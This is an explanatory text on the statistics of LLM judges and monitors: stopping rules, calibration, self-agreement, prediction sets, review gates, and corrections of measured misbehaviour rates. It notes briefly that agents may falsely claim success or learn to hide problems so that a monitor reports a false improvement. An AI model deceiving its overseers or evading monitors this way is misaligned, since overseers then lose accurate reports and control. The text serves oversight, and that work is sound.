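Giving every item the same number of runs wastes most of them on clear cases. The simplest way to use fewer runs is to stop when the remaining votes cannot change the result. In a best-of-five vote, that means stopping once three verdicts agree. If the judge gives its usual verdict on an item 80 percent of the time, this takes 3.6 runs on average instead of five.

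Other methods give more runs to items whose scores vary more. To give every item's average the same standard error, a developer needs runs in proportion to the variance, so an item with a standard deviation of 1 point needs four times as many runs as an item with 0.5. The developer doesn't know the variance at first, and two scores can match by chance. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* therefore allocates calls by the highest variance that is still plausible given the scores so far.

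High variance does not always mean that more runs are useful. If the pass mark is 6, an item that averages 9 clearly passes even if its scores vary by a point, while an item that averages 6.1 may need many runs. Lail and Markham found that the spread of a response's scores was only a weak sign that the judge was wrong. When they used the spread of GPT-5.4 mini's scores to decide how many scores to request from GPT-5.4, they reached 74.9 percent accuracy at 1.6 times the basic cost. Averaging eight scores from the mini model gave 79.2 percent at 1.2 times the basic cost.

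*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. For each item and group of items, it tracks a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value. When a model's success rate seems to be below 1 percent, the tool requires a much narrower interval to avoid stopping before a rare success appears.

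In nine tests with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, optstop would have saved 57 to 97 percent of the runs and changed the overall scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those savings apply when estimating the average score for a whole benchmark. In one test, the tool stopped after 54 of 2,000 runs, so it sampled at most 54 of the 200 items. A monitor could save far fewer runs because it needs a verdict on every transcript.

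Stopping rules can also make an evaluation look more accurate by leaving the hard items undecided. In *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026), one adaptive rule used an average of 3.9 calls instead of five. It decided only 57 percent of the items and was right on 90 percent of those, while a single call decided every item and was right on 66 percent.

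Repeated scoring can also mislead when the statistical model is wrong. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* tested a method that assumed each item's scores cluster around one value, but Gemma-4-31B's scores sometimes clustered at both ends of the scale. The method concentrated its extra calls on those items, and its intervals soon contained the true value only 13 to 23 percent of the time.

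### Fixing the number of runs in advance

An overseer who decides when to stop by looking at the verdicts can easily bias the result. If the judge passes a transcript on 30 percent of runs, a majority vote over five runs passes it 16 percent of the time. If the overseer instead stops as soon as passes outnumber fails, and allows up to five runs, the transcript passes 39 percent of the time, which is worse than using a single run.

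Zhu and Zhang recommend measuring the judge's noise in a small pilot, then fixing the number of calls and the method of combining them before the real test. They also advise simulating the planned rule to check that a good judge would pass and a poor one would fail. Their own project made almost 53,000 calls, and a pilot of about a thousand would have shown them beforehand that their requirements could not be met.

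A written plan for repeated judging should settle these points:

1. The smallest difference that matters, such as half a point from the pass mark, and the number of runs needed to detect it.
2. The rule for combining verdicts, including what happens after a tie or an unreadable reply.
3. Any condition for adding runs, and the maximum number.
4. A promise to keep every verdict, including the ones that disagree with the rest.

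The third point allows an overseer to run the judge more times on unclear items without choosing the result. For example, the plan could require three runs on every transcript and, if they are not unanimous, exactly 12 more, followed by a majority vote over all 15. A clear transcript, on which the judge gives its usual verdict 98 percent of the time, would take 3.7 runs on average. The log-file transcript would take 10.6 and get the judge's usual verdict 93 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent if the plan always required 15 runs. If nine transcripts in ten were clear and the rest were like the log-file one, the average would be 4.4 runs.

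Such a plan adds runs only when the judge's verdicts on a transcript differ. If an agent falsely claims success and the judge accepts the claim in the first three runs, the transcript passes with no further runs.

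## Calibrating scores, abstaining and correcting measured rates

An overseer can correct a judge that is consistently too lenient by collecting human labels and learning from them how the judge's scores relate to the right ones. Running the judge more times cannot correct this leniency.

Calibration replaces each score with the value that the labels suggest it stands for. Suppose the labels show that the judge of the log-file transcript scores such cases 0.4 too high. Subtracting 0.4 from every score lowers the transcript's average from 6.2 to the 5.8 it deserves, and its pass rate falls from 69 percent of runs to 31 percent. Raising the pass mark from 6 to 6.4 would have the same effect. The scores still vary as much as before, and two runs still reach opposite decisions 43 percent of the time. If noise puts a worse response above a better one, rescaling that preserves the order of scores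 won't correct the ranking either.

### Fitting a calibration map

A calibration map is a rule that turns a judge's scores into estimates of human scores. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) describes it as a lightweight mapping learned from a small labelled set, without retraining the judge. The labelled items should be a random sample of the workload, and labellers should not see the judge's verdicts. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls labels toward the verdict.

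If the judge gives a probability of a pass, a common choice is Platt scaling:

$p = \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-(a\ell+b)}}$

Here $\ell$ is the log-odds of the judge's probability, and the labels determine $a$ and $b$. The shift $b$ corrects leniency or strictness, while $a$ corrects probabilities that are too extreme or too close to 50 percent. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is −0.3, a probability of 90 percent becomes 69 percent.

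Isotonic regression is more flexible because it allows any map in which a higher score never gets a lower value. Suppose a judge gives equally many responses scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the average human scores for these groups are 4.8, 6.0, 5.6 and 7.1. The averages for 6 and 7 are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their mean, 5.8. It can therefore create ties, but it never reverses a ranking.

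*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several calibration maps on the combined verdicts of panels of judges. Isotonic regression overfitted when the combined scores took only a few distinct values. The researchers recommend Platt scaling as a fallback when labels are scarce, since it fits only two parameters.

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models scored diagnoses more strictly than panels of doctors did. The researchers fitted a separate isotonic map for each judge and each kind of score, using 300 expert scores of model diagnoses and 30 of diagnoses made on the ward. The maps removed the average difference from the experts but also squeezed the scores together, because 5 was still the highest possible score. The three judges agreed with each other much more closely afterwards. This was expected because all three had been fitted to the same experts,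 and it doesn't show that they had become better at telling good diagnoses from bad ones.

A calibration map can change the ranking if it uses more than the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds response length, because judges often favour long answers whatever their quality, and this improved the accuracy of the rankings. The map removes a systematic error that its designers anticipated, but the randomness of a single draw remains.

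### Matching the map to its use

A calibration map that gets average scores right can still get pass rates wrong. Suppose responses that the judge scores 6.2 deserve 5.8 on average, but 40 percent of them deserve at least 6. The map changes all their scores to 5.8, so if the pass mark is 6, they all fail, including the 40 percent that should pass.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) measured this problem by comparing judges' scores with workers' ratings. Isotonic calibration reduced the error in the mean to at most 0.003 for nearly all the judges. Applying a threshold to the calibrated scores still gave a share of acceptable items that was off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly cut that error to 0.1 points or less. However, a constant set without using the judge's scores did about as well, so an accurate overall share is not evidence that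 a judge can tell items apart.

The map also has to fit the number of runs the overseer will use. Suppose the quality of responses has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and a single score adds random error with the same standard deviation. On average, half of a single score's distance from 6 is then noise, so the best estimate for a response scored 8 is 7. For an average of four scores, only a fifth of the distance is noise, so the best estimate for an average of 8 is 7.6. An overseer who fits the map to single scores and applies it to averages of four will pull every estimate too far toward the mean. The response averaging 8 would be estimated at 7 and wrongly fail a pass mark of 7.5. Majority votes and panels also need maps fitted to the number of runs they use, and any change to the prompt or the judge model requires a new map.

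### When self-agreement predicts a correct verdict

Self-agreement seems to offer a measure of confidence without labels. If a judge passes a transcript in ten runs out of ten, an overseer may trust the verdict more than if the runs had split seven to three. Self-agreement can reveal only random errors, because a systematic error repeats on every run.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (September 2026), two small open models scored 300 short responses from 0 to 100, three times each.

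| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average excess over human score | 23 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. Disagreement among people can't explain the low correlations, because nine people rated every response and their ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.97. Both judges are old, and all the responses came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so we can infer little about current judges from these figures.

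A judge can give different reasons for the same verdict from run to run. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four models check whether 320 AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. The judges answered yes-or-no questions at temperature zero and repeated each check 90 times. Verdicts agreed more than 99 percent of the time. Shergadwala then grouped the justifications by content and measured the share of runs in the largest group. That share was above 90 percent when the judges looked for particular items in the text, such as project examples, but 19 percent when they checked whether a review stayed within 200 words, because they kept reporting different word counts.

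Those counts can't all be right, so an auditor should not rely on them. The verdict may still be correct, since counts of 185 words on one run and 192 on another are both under the limit, but the study did not compare the verdicts with an answer key. Shergadwala attributes the varying counts to judges inventing evidence to support a verdict of compliance, though rough counting would produce the same pattern. Under either explanation, the study is right to recommend that a program count the words and the judge handle only what a program cannot check.

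The largest tests of self-agreement as a measure of confidence use exam questions with known answers. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each person's run had 50 answers per question. The rank correlation between self-agreement and a correct majority answer ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows the results for difficult science questions with four options.

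| Model | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer wrong in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 repeated its answers across runs most often but was no more accurate than the mini model, so its consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would get more of the questions right.

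Self-agreement worked better on competition mathematics, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that is guessing among so many answers will rarely repeat the same one. A pass-or-fail judge has only two verdicts, so its results are likely to resemble the multiple-choice case. An overseer can make self-agreement more useful by calibrating it like any other score. For example, when GPT-4.1 agrees with itself at least 80 percent of the time on a science question, the overseer should treat its answer as having a 52 percent chance of being right.

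### Prediction sets

Split conformal prediction takes a different approach and gives a range of scores that probably contains the human one. For scores from 1 to 5 and a target of 90 percent, it works like this:

1. Collect items that both the judge and people have scored.
2. For each item, calculate the size of the difference between the two scores.
3. Sort the $n$ differences and take the one in position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up. Call it $\hat q$.
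4. For a new item, list every score within $\hat q$ of the judge's score. This list is the prediction set.

Suppose there are 19 labelled items, and the judge's score matched the human score on nine, differed by one point on nine and differed by two on one. The position is 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, and the 18th smallest difference is 1. If the judge gives a new item a 4, the item's prediction set is 3, 4 and 5.

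The method assumes only that the new item is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that any order of the 20 items is equally likely. The distribution of the errors can have any shape. When the 20 differences are sorted, the new item's is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that it is no larger than the 18th is at least 90 percent.

That guarantee holds on average over many items, not for each one. If 90 percent of transcripts are easy and their sets contain the human score 95 percent of the time, the sets for the other 10 percent could contain it only 45 percent of the time, and the average would still be 90 percent. The guarantee also fails if the workload changes, for example when a new agent writes different kinds of reports.

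*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, ICML 2026) tested the method on 240 summaries with four judges, all old by 2026. The sets met the 90 percent target for every judge and criterion. Gupta and Kumar propose using the width of a set to identify unreliable verdicts. They would accept a score if its set has one or two values and consider asking a person if it contains all five.

| Criterion | Average number of scores in the set, out of 5 | Correlation of width with the judge's error |
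|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| Coherence | 3.9 | 0.16 |
| Factual consistency | 4.8 | 0.34 |
| Fluency | 4.9 | 0.15 |

When Gupta and Kumar pooled all the criteria, set width correlated with error at 0.58. Much of this correlation comes from differences between criteria, and the method itself creates part of it, because a criterion with larger errors gets a larger $\hat q$ and wider sets. Width is therefore useful for deciding which criteria to trust. For fluency and factual consistency, the sets ruled out almost nothing, so an overseer following the proposed rule would send nearly every summary to a person.

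Width is much less useful for picking out individual items. For a given judge and criterion, it depends only on the score. If $\hat q$ is 2, a score of 3 always gets all five values and a score of 5 always gets three, however clear or confusing the summary is. Gupta and Kumar found that different judges tended to give wide sets to the same documents and concluded that width measures difficulty. But judges that gave those documents similar scores would produce the same result. Gupta and Kumar suggest adding the judge's confidence or token probabilities to the calculation, which could make the sets reflect the item better. A confident systematic error would still get a narrow set.

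Gupta and Kumar's other test needs no labels. The judges compared eight summaries of each article in pairs, and the researchers looked for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. At most 4.1 percent of triples formed a cycle, but 33 to 67 percent of articles had at least one, depending on the judge and criterion. Eight summaries form 56 triples, so one or two near ties can produce a cycle. Repairing the cycles did not reliably improve the rankings, and the researchers recommend using the cycles to choose articles for human review.

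### Passing unclear items on

A judge can abstain on an unclear item, as the "equal" option allows in pairwise judging. The overseer then passes the item to a stronger judge or a person.

A gate can use prediction sets by passing an item if every score in its set passes, failing it if every score fails, and sending it to a person otherwise. With a pass mark of 4 and a $\hat q$ of 1, an item scored 5 passes automatically, a 1 or 2 fails, and a 3 or 4 goes to a person. An automatic decision can be wrong only when the human score lies outside the set, so at most about 10 percent of all items are decided wrongly by the gate. The error rate among automatic decisions can be higher. If the gate decides 60 percent of items itself, up to one in six of those decisions could be wrong.

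Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, show how much work an agreement rule saves and how many errors it leaves. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions from finance exams and similar sources, each in its original form and three altered versions, such as a paraphrase or reordered options. The researchers scored agreement among the answers from 0 to 1 and treated scores of at least 0.8 as reliable. The table assumes that people correct every error they review.

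| Items sent to a person | Number reviewed, of 23,170 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,014 |
| A random sample | 2,378 | About 1,807 |
| Those with agreement below 0.8 | 2,378 | 1,213 |

A third of the low-agreement items were wrong, so reviewing them catches nearly four times as many errors as reviewing a random sample of the same size. But 60 percent of all errors were among the items the rule accepted. A stricter rule would hardly help, because for more than three-quarters of these errors the model gave the same wrong answer in every version. Even if people reviewed every item on which the versions did not all agree, about 5 percent of all items would still be wrong.

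A second model would miss many of these errors too. On questions that both models answered, they shared 159 confident errors, when about 45 would be expected if their errors were independent. The study tested models on answering questions, not judging, so the share of consistent errors may differ for a monitor. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring this share on a small labelled sample before relying on agreement in a new field. If the true error rate among accepted items is about 6 percent, a random sample of 300 of them estimates it to within about 2.6 percentage points. Without such a sample, reviewers would not see the errors that the judge makes with confidence.

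The best threshold for review depends on the costs of wrong decisions and of reviews. If a wrong decision costs 20 times as much as a review, a review that reliably catches errors is worth doing whenever the chance of an error is above 5 percent. Applying this rule requires calibrated probabilities. An overseer who treated 95 percent self-agreement by GPT-4.1 as a 5 percent chance of error would review far too few of its answers to the science questions.

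Sending unclear items to a stronger judge costs less than sending them to a person, but it helps only if that judge gets more of them right. Suppose 10 percent of items are unclear, the first judge gets 60 percent of them right, and the second gets 75 percent right at ten times the price. Using the second judge on those items raises overall accuracy by 1.5 points and doubles the total cost. In Ding's data, a system that used self-agreement to choose between models did worse than always using GPT-4.1 mini.

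### Correcting a measured rate

An overseer often wants to know how common misbehaviour is, not which transcripts contain it. The share of transcripts that a monitor flags is a biased estimate of this rate, but it can be corrected using a few labelled transcripts. The correction uses the monitor's sensitivity (the share of bad transcripts it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless transcripts it does not flag).

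Suppose a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8 percent of 10,000 transcripts. The corrected rate is

$\theta = \dfrac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \dfrac{0.08 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.04$

where $p$ is the flagged share. The true rate is 4 percent, half of what the flags suggest. To check, 4 percent of 10,000 is 400 bad transcripts, of which the monitor flags 320. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,600 harmless ones, or 480, which makes 800 flags in total.

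Epidemiologists know this formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and point out that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For the monitor in the example, false positives and false negatives cancel out at a true rate of 20 percent.

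The correction fixes the total but doesn't change any individual decision. The formula doesn't show which 480 of the 800 flagged transcripts are false alarms, or which 80 bad transcripts the monitor missed. A total can be nearly correct even when many decisions are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but its measured rate was off by only 4 percentage points because the errors partly cancelled out.

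The sensitivity and specificity must be those of the procedure that produced the flags. If the overseer takes a majority vote of three independent runs, sensitivity rises to 0.90 and specificity to 0.99, and the vote flags about 4.3 percent of the transcripts. Putting that share into the formula with the single-run error rates would give an impossible estimate of about −1 percent.

### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

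The overseer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labels, and small errors in them can matter a great deal. With $n$ transcripts, $m_0$ labelled harmless ones and $m_1$ labelled bad ones, the standard error is approximately

$\dfrac{1}{J}\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{(1-\theta)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \dfrac{\theta^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$

Here $q_1$ is sensitivity, $q_0$ is specificity, and $J$ is $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. With 100 labelled transcripts of each kind, the estimate of 4 percent has a margin of error of 5.5 points, so the data are compatible with no misbehaviour. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity. With 1,000 labelled harmless transcripts instead of 100, the margin would fall to 1.9 points, while monitoring more transcripts would barely change it.

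Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two kinds of transcript. In this example, it assigns about 170 of 200 labels to harmless transcripts, which reduces the margin from 5.5 to 4.3 points.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether the two comments in each pair were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper's confidence intervals include the uncertainty in both rates, which is important because the specificity estimate is based on only three false alarms. If the model had called 5 percent of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be 2.2 percent. With one more false alarm among the 94 dissimilar pairs, the corrected rate would be 0.9 percent, and with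 one fewer it would be 3.4 percent.

With very few labels, the formula can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating specificity on one set of films, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the transcripts, and the overseer subtracts the monitor's average error on that sample from the share of all transcripts it flags. Suppose the monitor flags 8 percent of all transcripts. In a sample of 500, it flags 45, but people find only 24 bad ones. The monitor overcounted by 21, or 4.2 percent of the sample, so the corrected rate is 8 − 4.2 = 3.8 percent.

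A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the monitor's contribution by a weight chosen to minimize the estimate's variance. If the monitor is nearly useless, the weight approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. The formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allow a direct comparison for the example monitor, using 10,000 transcripts of which people label a random 500.

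| Method | Margin of error around 4% |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | ±2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.1 points |
| Human labels alone | ±1.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.5 points |

Two of the corrections do worse than ignoring the monitor. PPI++ does better, but its gain is equivalent to about 190 extra labels, even though the monitor was run on all 10,000 transcripts.

Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human votes for a tenth of the data. In some cases, the uncorrected 90 percent intervals never contained the true rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, while intervals based on the judges' sensitivity and specificity were 76 to 96 points wide. But the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given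 intervals about 25 points wide by the usual formula, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a correction based on sensitivity and specificity beats using the same labels for a direct human estimate. If the judge's two error rates are equal, it has to be right at least 85 percent of the time when half of the items are bad, which is the most favourable case, and about 97 percent of the time when 4 percent are bad. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

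### When error rates change

People often label a set of transcripts once and reuse it for months. If misbehaviour becomes more common but the monitor's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the correction based on those two values still works. Suppose the true rate doubles from 4 to 8 percent, and the share of transcripts flagged rises from 8 to 11 percent. This correction returns the true rate of 8 percent. Prediction-powered inference with last month's labels would subtract the old average error of 4 points and give 7 percent, because the monitor now overcounts by only 3 points. It therefore needs fresh labels whenever the true rate may have changed.

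Neither method can safely use old labels if the monitor's error rates change. Suppose the agents start writing reports in a new style and specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93. The monitor then flags 9.9 percent, and the old correction gives 6.6 percent, although the true rate of misbehaviour is still 4 percent. If the agents instead get better at hiding problems and sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the corrected rate falls to 2.9 percent, and an overseer would see an improvement even though the agents misbehave as often as before.

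Comparing two models is especially risky, because a judge may catch one model's mistakes more often than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
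|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One sensitivity and specificity for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate sensitivity and specificity | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting with the same error rates for both models made a wrong conclusion much worse, and the interval did not reflect the error. The judge had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where it was barely better than guessing. PPI++ identified the correct leader but overstated its lead.

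Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model and making weaker claims if $J$ is low or differs between models. This check can reveal problems, but it can also miss them. On mathematics questions, for example, the difference in $J$ could be due to chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.
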